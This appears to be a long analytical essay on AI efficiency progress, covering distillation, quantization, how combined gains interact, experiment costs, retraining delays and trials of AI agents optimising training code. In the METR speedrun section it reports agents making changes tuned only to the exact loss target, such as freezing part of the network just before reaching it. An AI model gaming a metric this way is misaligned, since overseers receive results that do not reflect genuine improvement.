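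### Whether cheaper inference is a by-product of better large models

Byrnes attributed most of the fall in running costs to distillation from ever better large models. The experiments partly support him, since a student gained much more when its teacher had learned something new. But the capacity gap suggests that a student of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from better teachers. Fang and colleagues showed that improving the method also helps, since they got better results from the same kinds of teachers and students.

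Overtraining may also explain a large part of the fall. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size falls by 42% each year, which would cut the cost of running models by a factor of 1.7. On a log scale, that is nearly half of the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices. The true share is probably lower, because an overtrained model is less capable than a Chinchilla-optimal one trained with the same compute, and some of the trend comes from sparse models. Developers can also distil and overtrain the same model, so the shares explained by distillation and overtraining can't simply be added. Still, much of the progress in inference seems to come from how developers train models, though not necessarily from better large models.

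The returns on inference research would then depend partly on progress in training. Suppose better teachers accounted for two-thirds of the 3.2-fold gain, on a log scale. If progress in large models slowed by half, the yearly gain in inference would fall to 2.2-fold, and if it stopped, to 1.5-fold. Part of that progress has come from larger training runs, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging. Estimates based on past prices would therefore overstate that laboratory's returns on inference research.

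## Tests of whether different gains multiply or overlap

Overtraining, distillation and quantization can each make a model several times cheaper to run. Combining them may save more or less than the product of their separate savings, because each improvement can change how much the others help. Forecasts often multiply the yearly rates for several kinds of progress without accounting for this. In experiments, combined improvements have overlapped in some cases and reinforced each other in others. Some forecasts also count the same gain twice, which is an arithmetic error whatever the experiments find.

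### The interaction test

A simple test compares the gain from using improvements together with what multiplication predicts:

interaction ratio = joint gain / product of the separate gains

The ratio is the combined gain from two changes divided by the product of their separate gains. A ratio of 1 means that the gains multiply. Below 1 they overlap, and above 1 they reinforce each other. Suppose two data filters each double training efficiency when used alone. If both remove the same spam, using them together still doubles efficiency, and the ratio is 2 / (2 × 2), or 0.5.

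This reading assumes that researchers measure each separate gain by adding one improvement to the old system. Ablations usually remove one improvement at a time from the new system, which reverses the result. Removing either filter does no harm because the other still catches the spam, so each filter seems worthless and the ratio is 2 / (1 × 1), or 2. With two improvements, the ratio from removal is always the inverse of the ratio from addition.

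Gains multiply by definition when each is measured on top of the last, so a forecaster can compound a yearly rate over several years if the rate holds. Rates that researchers measured separately for different kinds of progress may not multiply, because the gains may overlap.

### Speeding up parts of a task

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, and one part of it takes 40. Making that part four times faster cuts it to 10 minutes and the whole job to 70, a speed-up of 1.43. Making the other 60 minutes of work twice as fast instead also cuts the job to 70 minutes. With both changes the job takes 40 minutes, a speed-up of 2.5, whereas multiplying the speed-ups of the two parts would give 8.

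Multiplying the two whole-job speed-ups gives 1.43 × 1.43, or about 2.04, which is slightly too low. The interaction ratio is 1.2 because shrinking one part makes the other a larger share of what remains. If both changes applied to the same 40-minute part instead, the job would take 65 minutes and the ratio would be 0.86.

Researchers have to convert figures for one component, such as kernel speed or KV cache size, into effects on the whole task before combining them. Even then, the result depends on whether the improvements affect the same part of the task.

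### Model components, datasets and compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* directly tests whether gains multiply or overlap by reverting four components of a small transformer one at a time, then all together. The table shows the results, along with ratios for two other combinations, calculated from figures given earlier.

| Combination | Product of separate gains | Joint gain | Ratio |
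|---|---|---|---|
| Four transformer components, joint gain from fitted curves | 3.55 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| The same components, joint gain from individual training runs | 3.55 | 2.7 | 0.76 |
| Public datasets and model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 44 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Transformer instead of LSTM, with 30 times the compute | 237 | 870 | 3.7 |

The separate gains for the four components seem to come from individual training runs, so 0.76 is probably the fairer figure. Either way, multiplying published ablation results overstates the total gain, here by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7.

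But the team measured each component's gain by removing it, so a ratio below 1 suggests that the components work better together. The team similarly explains that a modern car with a Model T engine might perform worse than the original Model T, because the car's other parts weren't designed for that engine. Testing each old part this way would overestimate how much each new part had contributed. The result therefore doesn't show that earlier components made later ones less valuable.

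The paper also compares the modern transformer with an LSTM and finds a joint gain of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. The ratio of 0.36 adds little independent evidence. Both numbers include the full gain from the LSTM to the early transformer, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four components.

The experiment with public datasets and recipes is more relevant to forecasts because it combines two kinds of progress. In small models, the joint gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains. But the transformer and extra compute strongly reinforced each other, so a calculation of effective compute that assumed a fixed efficiency gain would have understated their combined effect by a factor of almost four.

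### Filters that suit one scale

Data filtering may have the opposite relationship with compute. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) used experiments on models that learn from images and captions to argue that developers should choose how strictly to filter based on their compute budget. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for language models, including when strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it. The Apple study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, and the experiments by Mohri and colleagues also support this.

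If a filter gives a 3-fold gain in small runs and a 1.5-fold gain in runs with 1,000 times as much compute, the ratio of the combined gain from the filter and the extra compute to the product of their separate gains is 0.5. A developer can recover some of the lost gain by loosening the filter.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) casts doubt on the pattern. Its team trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time, using a quality classifier to select different shares of the text. After accounting for noise, they found no clear trend in the best share to keep. They suggest that the Apple result differs because it relies on extrapolation, but this can explain only part of the disagreement. Although the Apple team extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the best share had already risen from 3% to about 10% within the range it tested. The overlap between strict filtering and compute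 is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Reinforcement learning on better base models

Pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to reinforce each other. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, which covered 36 combinations of the two, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly constant number of points to a model's score:

score = score at a reference amount of compute + B × log₁₀(compute / reference amount)

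B was larger for models pretrained on more tokens, and its correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84. The number of parameters mattered less. The paper's mathematical language model showed the same relationship across 14 checkpoints.

Suppose that more pretraining adds 10 points, and that ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 4 points to the weaker model but 6 to the stronger one. Together they add 16 points, 2 more than the sum of their separate gains (10 + 4). If 5 points are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, the extra 2 points give an interaction ratio of 10^(2/5), or about 2.5.

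However, this reinforcement applies to success on the first attempt. When each model had 16 attempts at a puzzle, more reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. A test that is too easy can also hide reinforcement, because a strong model has few points left to gain. B shrank for this reason on Shen and colleagues' easier puzzles.

These experiments varied the amount of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They don't show whether a better reinforcement learning method helps a better base model more. The scaling curves from Khatri and colleagues can't show this either, because each curve applies to a fixed base model.

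Post-training methods can also undo each other's gains. In one case, distillation from a slightly stronger teacher erased nearly all of a small model's earlier gains from reinforcement learning.

### Quantizing overtrained models

Overtraining produces a smaller model and quantization stores it in fewer bits, so a developer would like to use both. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that they interfere. They pretrained 465 models, most with 30 million to 220 million parameters, and measured how much the loss rose when they quantized models after training. In simplified form, their equation is:

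added loss = K × (D/N)^g × e^(−P/c)

D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, P is the number of bits per parameter after quantization, and K, g and c are positive constants. Overtraining raises D/N and therefore increases the damage from quantization. If g were 0.5, for example, quantization would do ten times as much damage to a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter as to one trained on 20. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding the parameters destroys more of it. With enough training data or few enough bits, further training made the quantized model worse.

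Suppose overtraining cuts the cost of running a model by a factor of 2, and storing an ordinary model in 4 bits cuts it by a factor of 3 with an acceptable loss of quality. If the overtrained model needs at least 8 bits to keep the loss acceptable, and 8-bit storage cuts its cost by a factor of 1.9, the joint saving is 3.8-fold instead of 6-fold, which gives an interaction ratio of about 0.63.

Developers can probably avoid some of this overlap. Kumar and colleagues found that later quantization did less damage to models trained at low precision. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes much of the damage to the usual practice of shrinking the training steps towards the end of a run. In openly released models, the damage rose abruptly when the steps shrank, however much data the models had seen. Averaging the parameters from several runs produced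 a model that quantization damaged less than the model from any single run. A developer might therefore be able to overtrain a model and still quantize it heavily.

Kumar and colleagues also found a case where effects do multiply. They lowered the precision of the parameters, the KV cache and the activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) during training. Each change acted as if it removed a share of the model's parameters, and constants fitted to each change separately predicted the effects of combinations about as well as constants fitted jointly. For example, if low-precision parameters and a low-precision cache each leave a model with 90% of its effective size, the two together leave 81%. This multiplication applies to the loss of quality, while the saving in chip time still depends on how long each part of the calculation takes.

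*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) likewise treats lower precision as a reduction in effective model size. This suggests that removing parameters and lowering precision use up the same spare capacity, so a model that has already lost many of its parameters may tolerate less quantization.

### Pruning and quantization

The memory savings from pruning and quantization multiply exactly. Removing half of a model's parameters and storing the rest in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the model to one-eighth of its original size. The effects on quality are harder to predict. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier studies assumed the two methods act independently.

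Kim and colleagues applied pairs of compression methods, such as pruning and quantization, in both orders to language and vision models. They found that the order affects performance, which means the methods' effects aren't independent. A compressed model generally performs better when the developer applies the less damaging method first, and the benefit of choosing the right order grows with the difference in damage between the two methods. According to an earlier proof, pruning and quantization do interact, but pruning should always come first. Kim and colleagues argue that this rule holds only for the simple methods the proof covered.

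The ratio for a pair of compression methods therefore depends on the order in which developers apply them and how aggressively they apply each one. Multiplying the largest saving each method achieves alone, without checking the quality of the combined model, will probably overestimate the total saving.

### Gains that should multiply

Some gains should be nearly independent because they affect different resources. Suppose better training data lets a model of the same size and design complete a research task with half as many tokens, and a better kernel halves the time needed to produce each token. The kernel performs the same calculation whatever values the parameters have, so its speedup still applies to the model trained on better data, and the task takes a quarter of the chip time.

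The same argument covers most serving software that leaves a model's output unchanged, such as better scheduling. It's weaker for speculative decoding, whose speed depends on how predictable the text is. It also fails if the training improvement changes the model's design or makes it write much longer answers, since the serving software may not suit the new workload.

### Multiplying yearly rates

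Even independent gains can be multiplied only if they are separate. In the earlier example of a ninefold training gain split evenly between parameters and tokens, a study of training records would measure a ninefold gain and a study of prices a threefold one. Multiplying them gives 27, but the same chips run only three times as many AI researchers. The product counts the smaller model twice, as a training gain and as an inference gain.

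The historical records show yearly gains of 2.7-fold in training and 3.2-fold in inference. The inference gain already includes any savings from smaller models, so multiplying the two rates to get 8.6 would count those savings twice. The number of AI researchers that a fixed set of inference chips can run grows only 3.2-fold a year.

The training gain also saves compute on training runs, but the savings on training and inference apply to separate parts of the compute budget, so they don't multiply. If a laboratory spends half its compute on training and half on inference, and these fall 2.7-fold and 3.2-fold, the same work takes 0.5/2.7 + 0.5/3.2, or about 34%, of the original compute. The overall gain is 2.9-fold, about a third of the 8.6-fold gain from multiplying the two.

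Post-training can be counted twice in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies an estimate of 25-fold yearly growth in AI researchers by 3 for post-training. The 25-fold figure relies on a price comparison between GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much cheaper model that scored higher on the same knowledge test. The fall in price already includes the effect of any post-training that helped the cheaper model reach that score. Other post-training gains might justify an extra factor, but the comparison can't show how large it should be.

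The paper projects a hundred-billion-fold increase in AI research effort over the next decade, or nearly 13-fold a year, by multiplying 10,000-fold growth in training compute, 1,000-fold growth in training efficiency and 10,000-fold growth in inference compute. Applying the square-root rule from one of its footnotes to effective training compute would lower the total to about 30 million-fold, or 5.6-fold a year. The larger figure therefore depends on the value of smarter researchers, which the measured rates don't show. According to another footnote, the inputs to training complement each other, so forecasters can't simply extrapolate from growth in one of them over many orders of magnitude.

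None of the experiments above combines a year's progress in pretraining, post-training and inference in one model. A laboratory could do this by building eight systems, one for each combination of last year's and this year's pretraining, post-training and serving software. It could then measure the chip time each system needs to complete the same research tasks equally well, and calculate an interaction ratio for each pair of improvements and for all three together.

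## What experiments cost and how long they take for each kind of research

Pretraining would be the slowest part of that test. A laboratory can reinstall last year's serving software in a day or so, but training a leading model takes about three months. Ordinary research has the same imbalance. An engineer can probably find out the same day whether an idea for a faster kernel works, while a researcher with a new model design may not be sure until a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars has finished. The returns to research effort, r, don't reflect this difference, because they relate progress to effort, and waiting for a result takes little effort.

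### Test cycles from kernels to architectures

The table gives examples for five kinds of research. The compute figures for scaffolds, data filters and reinforcement learning come from the tests by ARC Prize, the DataComp-LM team, and Khatri and colleagues, respectively. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The waiting times for data filters and reinforcement learning are GPU-hours divided by a plausible number of chips.

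| Kind of research | Compute for a test | Waiting time | Do small tests predict large-scale results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving kernel | No published figure, but often a few chips | Probably minutes to hours | Yes, for the same chip and model |
| Scaffold | $19,000 to $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | No published figure | Mostly, but the gain may change with the next model |
| Data filter | 26 GPU-hours for a small run, 3,700 for a 7-billion-parameter one | 3 hours on 8 chips, or 14 hours on 256 | Fairly well, but small runs favour strict filters |
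| Reinforcement learning recipe | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours | 4 days on 1,000 chips | Partly, since short runs can favour methods with a low ceiling |
| Pretraining architecture | From one chip for a tiny model to 40,000–100,000 chips for GPT-4.5's final run | 90 to 165 days for the final run | Often not |

Kernel engineers have the easiest task because they can time the kernel on the chip that will run it. Small tests can mislead researchers working on other parts of inference. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew.

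New pretraining methods need the most checking. OpenAI's Alex Paino and two colleagues discussed their work on GPT-4.5 in a recorded conversation. They began preparing about a year before the training run, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary. According to an article by Timewell, the team started from GPT-4's design, added changes one at a time, and checked that each still helped as the runs grew. The article warns that many ideas help in small runs but often make no difference or do harm in larger ones. The checks were also expensive. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the conversation, quotes the team as having had "a number of very large de-risking runs".

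Long test cycles also influence which research a lab chooses. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5, or pretraining a larger one first, would have taken OpenAI too much time or too much experiment compute. OpenAI instead concentrated on scaling up post-training and released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some recent progress in post-training may therefore be due to its shorter test cycle, regardless of its returns per unit of effort.

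### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs take up a small part of research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
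| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released, and other research. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often between experiments and while researchers fix errors. The OpenAI total is also uncertain, because it comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024.

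The split may have changed since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

If final training runs still used about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute, as they did in 2024, halving the compute they need would free only about 5% of the total. Halving the compute needed for everything else as well would free 50%. Reducing the compute needed for experiments therefore matters much more than reducing the compute needed for final runs.

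### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A laboratory with plenty of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would like to use labour in place of compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this is possible from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They fitted this equation:

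ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

When the average wage (w) rises by 1% relative to the price of compute (p), a company increases its ratio of research compute (K) to number of staff (H) by σ%. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

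They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour substitutes well for compute. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This lowered the estimate to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

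The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to staff while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Labour's share of spending fell over the same period. Companies therefore bought more compute as its relative price fell, which is consistent with compute being able to replace staff. But if the input is measured in near-frontier experiments, its share of spending grew even though its price rose, which we would also expect if companies couldn't do without those experiments.

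The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute at all four companies, based on one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation only estimates how staff numbers respond to wages and compute prices, which is weak evidence about experiments.

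The first estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. It is also too close to 1 to be conclusive.

Each version may be right for a different kind of research. Engineers who write kernels or scaffolds don't need frontier training runs, so more of them, or better ones, could make progress with little extra compute. Researchers who design architectures may need large runs because some improvements help far more at scale. Company totals combine all this work, and nobody has estimated σ separately for each kind.

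Davidson makes a similar argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He expects laboratories to use whichever route to better AI is least limited by compute. Giving labour and compute equal weight, he also calculates that a shortage of compute would limit the overall speed-up in software progress from unlimited AI labour to 6-fold if σ is 0.71, close to one estimate for American manufacturing, and to 32-fold if σ is 0.83. He thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion. A commenter objected that the calculation assumes labour and compute are in balance today, although compute has grown much faster.

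### The delay from retraining

A successful experiment doesn't make AI systems that do research more productive until the improvement reaches the model they run on. For most pretraining gains, this means training a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) estimates the resulting delay.

He starts from a growth model in which software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training runs must also take half as long. The lab can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to shorten the run instead of making the model smarter. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop. This assumes the lab can keep shortening its runs, which depends on how much of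 the training it can do in parallel.

Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios, where progress accelerates quickly. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining raises the requirement to two. With the median values in Forethought's larger model, the pace doubles only after about 20 doublings of software, so one more raises the requirement by about 5%.

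The 20% estimate assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research. In a separate spreadsheet model, Davidson assumes that AI suddenly automates all the research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in this model, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

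| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Some of that delay arises because the version with retraining uses half the compute for training, leaving less for research. But in the model, the laboratory can keep adding training to an existing system, and starting from scratch each time could cause a longer delay.

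Improvements to a finished model avoid this delay. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools, quantization and perhaps fine-tuning, and says these could allow very fast progress without retraining. New kernels, better scheduling and speculative decoding can also be applied to a finished model. But sparse experts and compressed attention usually require a newly trained model, so a large part of inference research still has to wait for pretraining.

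Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between. Olmo 3's post-training took about a fifth as long as its pretraining. Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's first reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much compute as training their base models. The savings in time and compute relative to pretraining shrink as laboratories devote more compute to reinforcement learning.

### Two kinds of research with equal returns

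Suppose two laboratories each run AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, and both have an r of 1. One works on kernels and can test and install an improvement every day. The other works on model designs that need fewer parameters and has to wait three months before it can use what it has learned. At their starting numbers, each laboratory's researchers would take 90 days to match all the effort that had already gone into their field. Whenever a laboratory doubles efficiency, its chips can run twice as many researchers.

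If the number of researchers stayed fixed, both laboratories would be five times as efficient after 360 days. Their results differ because the feedback compounds like interest. The kernel laboratory adds about 1.1% to its workforce every day and becomes 53 times as efficient. The design laboratory doubles its workforce every three months and becomes 16 times as efficient, even though a unit of effort is worth the same in both laboratories.

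Real kernels couldn't improve 53-fold. If the chips already ran at half their maximum speed, the kernel laboratory could only double its efficiency, and it would reach that limit after about 63 days. The design laboratory would catch up on day 90 and be twice as efficient as the kernel laboratory by day 180. A short test cycle is therefore most valuable where there is still a lot left to gain.

Long cycles also delay progress when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten successive rounds take ten days for the kernel laboratory and two and a half years for the design laboratory. Extra researchers can't remove that wait, although they can run smaller experiments in the meantime.

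### When efficiency gains make experiments cheaper

Davidson also replies that research depends on the number of experiments, and that compute matters only because researchers need it to run them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given capability. A growth model that holds the number of experiments constant because the number of chips is constant would then understate r. Tadepalli's model, which doesn't include experiment compute, also omits this effect.

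The effect could be large. Suppose the number of experiments grows in proportion to S^k, where S is again the level of software. Adding this to Forethought's equations gives

r = λ × (α + (1 − α) × k) / β

where α is the weight on labour. In the earlier example with α at 0.5 and λ/β at 1.6, r was 0.8. That is the case where k is 0 and software progress doesn't make experiments any cheaper. If k is 1, the number of experiments doubles whenever software does, and r is 1.6. A k of just 0.25 would be enough to reach the threshold of 1.

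For near-frontier experiments, however, k may be close to 0. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase the effective compute of experiments and of the frontier model by the same factor. The laboratory can therefore train more models at last year's level, but the number it can train at a fixed fraction of the current frontier model's effective compute doesn't change.

Whitfill and Wu's model allows for Davidson's point that small experiments can predict large-scale results. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs with a thousandth of the frontier compute, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments as it could at full scale, but this is a one-time increase. The number of useful experiments on the same chips would keep growing only if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating.

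Experiments are therefore most likely to get cheaper in research that can use models of a fixed capability. A team comparing ways to remove duplicate web pages may learn enough from models as capable as last year's, so more efficient training lets it run more comparisons. Tests of how strictly to filter training data benefit less, because the best filter changes with the size of the training run. Testing an architecture whose advantage appears only above a certain amount of compute still requires a run of that size.

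More efficient inference makes experiments cheaper in other kinds of research. Testing a scaffold is almost entirely running a finished model, and reinforcement learning spends much of its compute generating attempts. If those attempts take 80% of the compute in a reinforcement learning experiment, cutting inference compute to a third would let the laboratory run 2.1 times as many experiments with the same compute. The benefit would shrink if researchers always tested on the newest model, since the best models have become more expensive to run. Kernel research gains little because its tests are already cheap.

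Most of the compute in an architecture experiment goes to training. If running the trained test models takes 5% of the total, the same threefold gain in inference efficiency allows only 3% more experiments. The laboratory could still run three times as many AI researchers, but those working on architectures would have to share almost the same number of training runs.

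## Trials in which AI agents do the efficiency research

When an AI agent does the research, its operator knows fairly precisely how much effort went in, because every token and GPU-hour has a price. If the agent works on a fixed task, such as making one program run faster, the operator can also measure the gain, then repeat the trial with a bigger budget and see how the gain changes. Price records and company totals allow none of this, so trials with agents come closest to measuring returns to research effort directly. Their main weakness is that people choose tasks partly for being easy to score.

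In July 2026, METR published the most detailed trial. Its agents were cheaper than people at small budgets but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Agents have done far better on problems that people had optimised less thoroughly.

### What a 1% improvement costs when people do the work

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

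To estimate what this work costs, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from its code. These estimates were too low for the six records that METR could check, so it scaled them up, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% improvement costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

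The true figure is probably higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours during the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records METR asked about took on average. The figure also leaves out the earlier research that the contributors borrowed from, and chip time, although each of the two had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total.

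The cost of a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This implies a β of about zero in the growth equation, meaning ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, each 1% had cost only about $200, mainly because contributors were importing existing techniques.

Even with data this detailed, r is hard to estimate. By METR's estimates, cumulative spending on labour rose from about $50,000 at record 19 to $250,000 at record 82, while training became about 2.3 times faster, which gives an r of about 0.5. If each 1% keeps costing $2,500, however, the next $250,000 would make training about 2.7 times faster, for an r of 1.4. Adding $1 million of earlier outside research to both totals would raise the first estimate from 0.5 to almost 5. The cost of the next 1% is a better measure for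 agents because it doesn't depend on how much past research is counted.

### Where the agents' curve crosses the human one

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. It gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and chip time, and let each work for up to five days with 32 H100 chips. All started from record 78, set in March 2026, whose training run took about 86 seconds. Training times vary from run to run, so METR afterwards repeated each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

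All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

METR recalculated the horizons of these two models assuming that a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and again assuming that it costs $10,000. Each recalculated horizon also gives a point on the agent's own curve. For example, if people need $1,000 per 1% and the agent's curve crosses theirs at $120, the agent must have achieved a 0.12% improvement after spending $120.

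| Model | Spending | Agent's gain | People's gain for the same money, at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $120 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,300 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $14,400 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | $160 | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| GPT-5.5 | $9,400 | 0.94% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.8 gained 1.2 points as its spending rose from $120 to $3,300, but only about 0.1 more as it rose to $14,400. (That last amount is above the $10,000 limit, so METR presumably extended the curve at its final level.) GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing when its spending quadrupled from $2,300. METR assumes that people's gains keep growing in proportion to spending.

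Ord describes the same pattern in METR's cost data for a broader set of tasks. The length of task that people complete rises roughly in proportion to their pay, while extra spending on agents brings smaller and smaller gains and eventually none. The human trend is partly a result of METR's method, which measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it.

METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly turns up the same ones. If that is right, cheaper inference would have done little for these agents, because more copies of the same model would stop finding improvements at about the same point. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggests that a better model would find more. Experiments also took about 70% to 90% of the money in most runs, so cutting the price of tokens to a third would have lowered the total cost by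 only 7% to 20%. METR thinks its harness wasted a lot of chip time, but doesn't expect a more efficient one to raise the maximum gain.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's redesign of the data-loading code, which the model found by timing individual training steps. Most other changes were small adjustments to settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution this way. The maintainer rejected several changes that worked only for this exact loss target, such as freezing part of the network just before training reached that target. Counting only the 60% that the maintainer would have accepted, Opus 4.8's gain is about 0.9%, or about $2,250 of human work at METR's rate.

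The trial may understate what agents can do. Record 78 already included some improvements that AI had found, METR didn't test people working with agents, and each model seems to have had only one long run. But nobody has checked whether the agents' improvements help larger models, and the maintainer expected them to be less useful elsewhere than typical human contributions.

Agents can be worth buying even when their returns flatten quickly. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) considers a company that keeps spending on agents until the last dollar brings in one dollar of value. Its spending as a share of the total value then equals the elasticity of the returns, which is the percentage rise in value from a 1% rise in spending. With an elasticity of 0.2, for example, the company spends 20 cents per dollar of value. A laboratory could therefore get excellent value from its agents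 while spending little on them, so its spending would be a poor measure of how much they contribute.

### Training code with more room to improve

A year earlier, agents could not reliably reproduce the speedrun's improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini could reproduce each record starting from the previous one. The models failed to match the human speedups even when the instructions described the exact code changes.

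In early 2026 Karpathy had an agent work on nanochat, his small language model, for two days. The agent edited the training code, trained a small model for up to five minutes, kept the change if the model predicted text better, and started again from there. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, as the newsletter article *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports.

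Karpathy's 11% gain on nanochat is about seven times the best gain in METR's trial, and it held up on a somewhat larger model, though one still far smaller than commercial models. The difference is probably due in large part to the starting point. An 11% gain would cost about $27,500 of human labour at the speedrun's recent rate, but only $2,200 at its early rate. Karpathy considered nanochat well tuned, but it had probably been through less competition than the speedrun program had after 78 records. He also measured the result himself, from a single run.

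Anthropic reports much larger gains, on a task whose starting program is much slower. It gives each new model code that trains a small language model on a CPU and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The article doesn't give the cost of the models' runs, so the results can't be placed on a curve like METR's.

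Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, but they may be close to the largest speedup the task allows. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic reports speedups of 51-fold for Claude Opus 4.7, 70-fold for Claude Mythos 5 and 69-fold for Opus 5. A harder version of the task starts from code that Anthropic had already optimised. Mythos 5 made this code 8.4 times faster, and Opus 5 made it 14 times faster.

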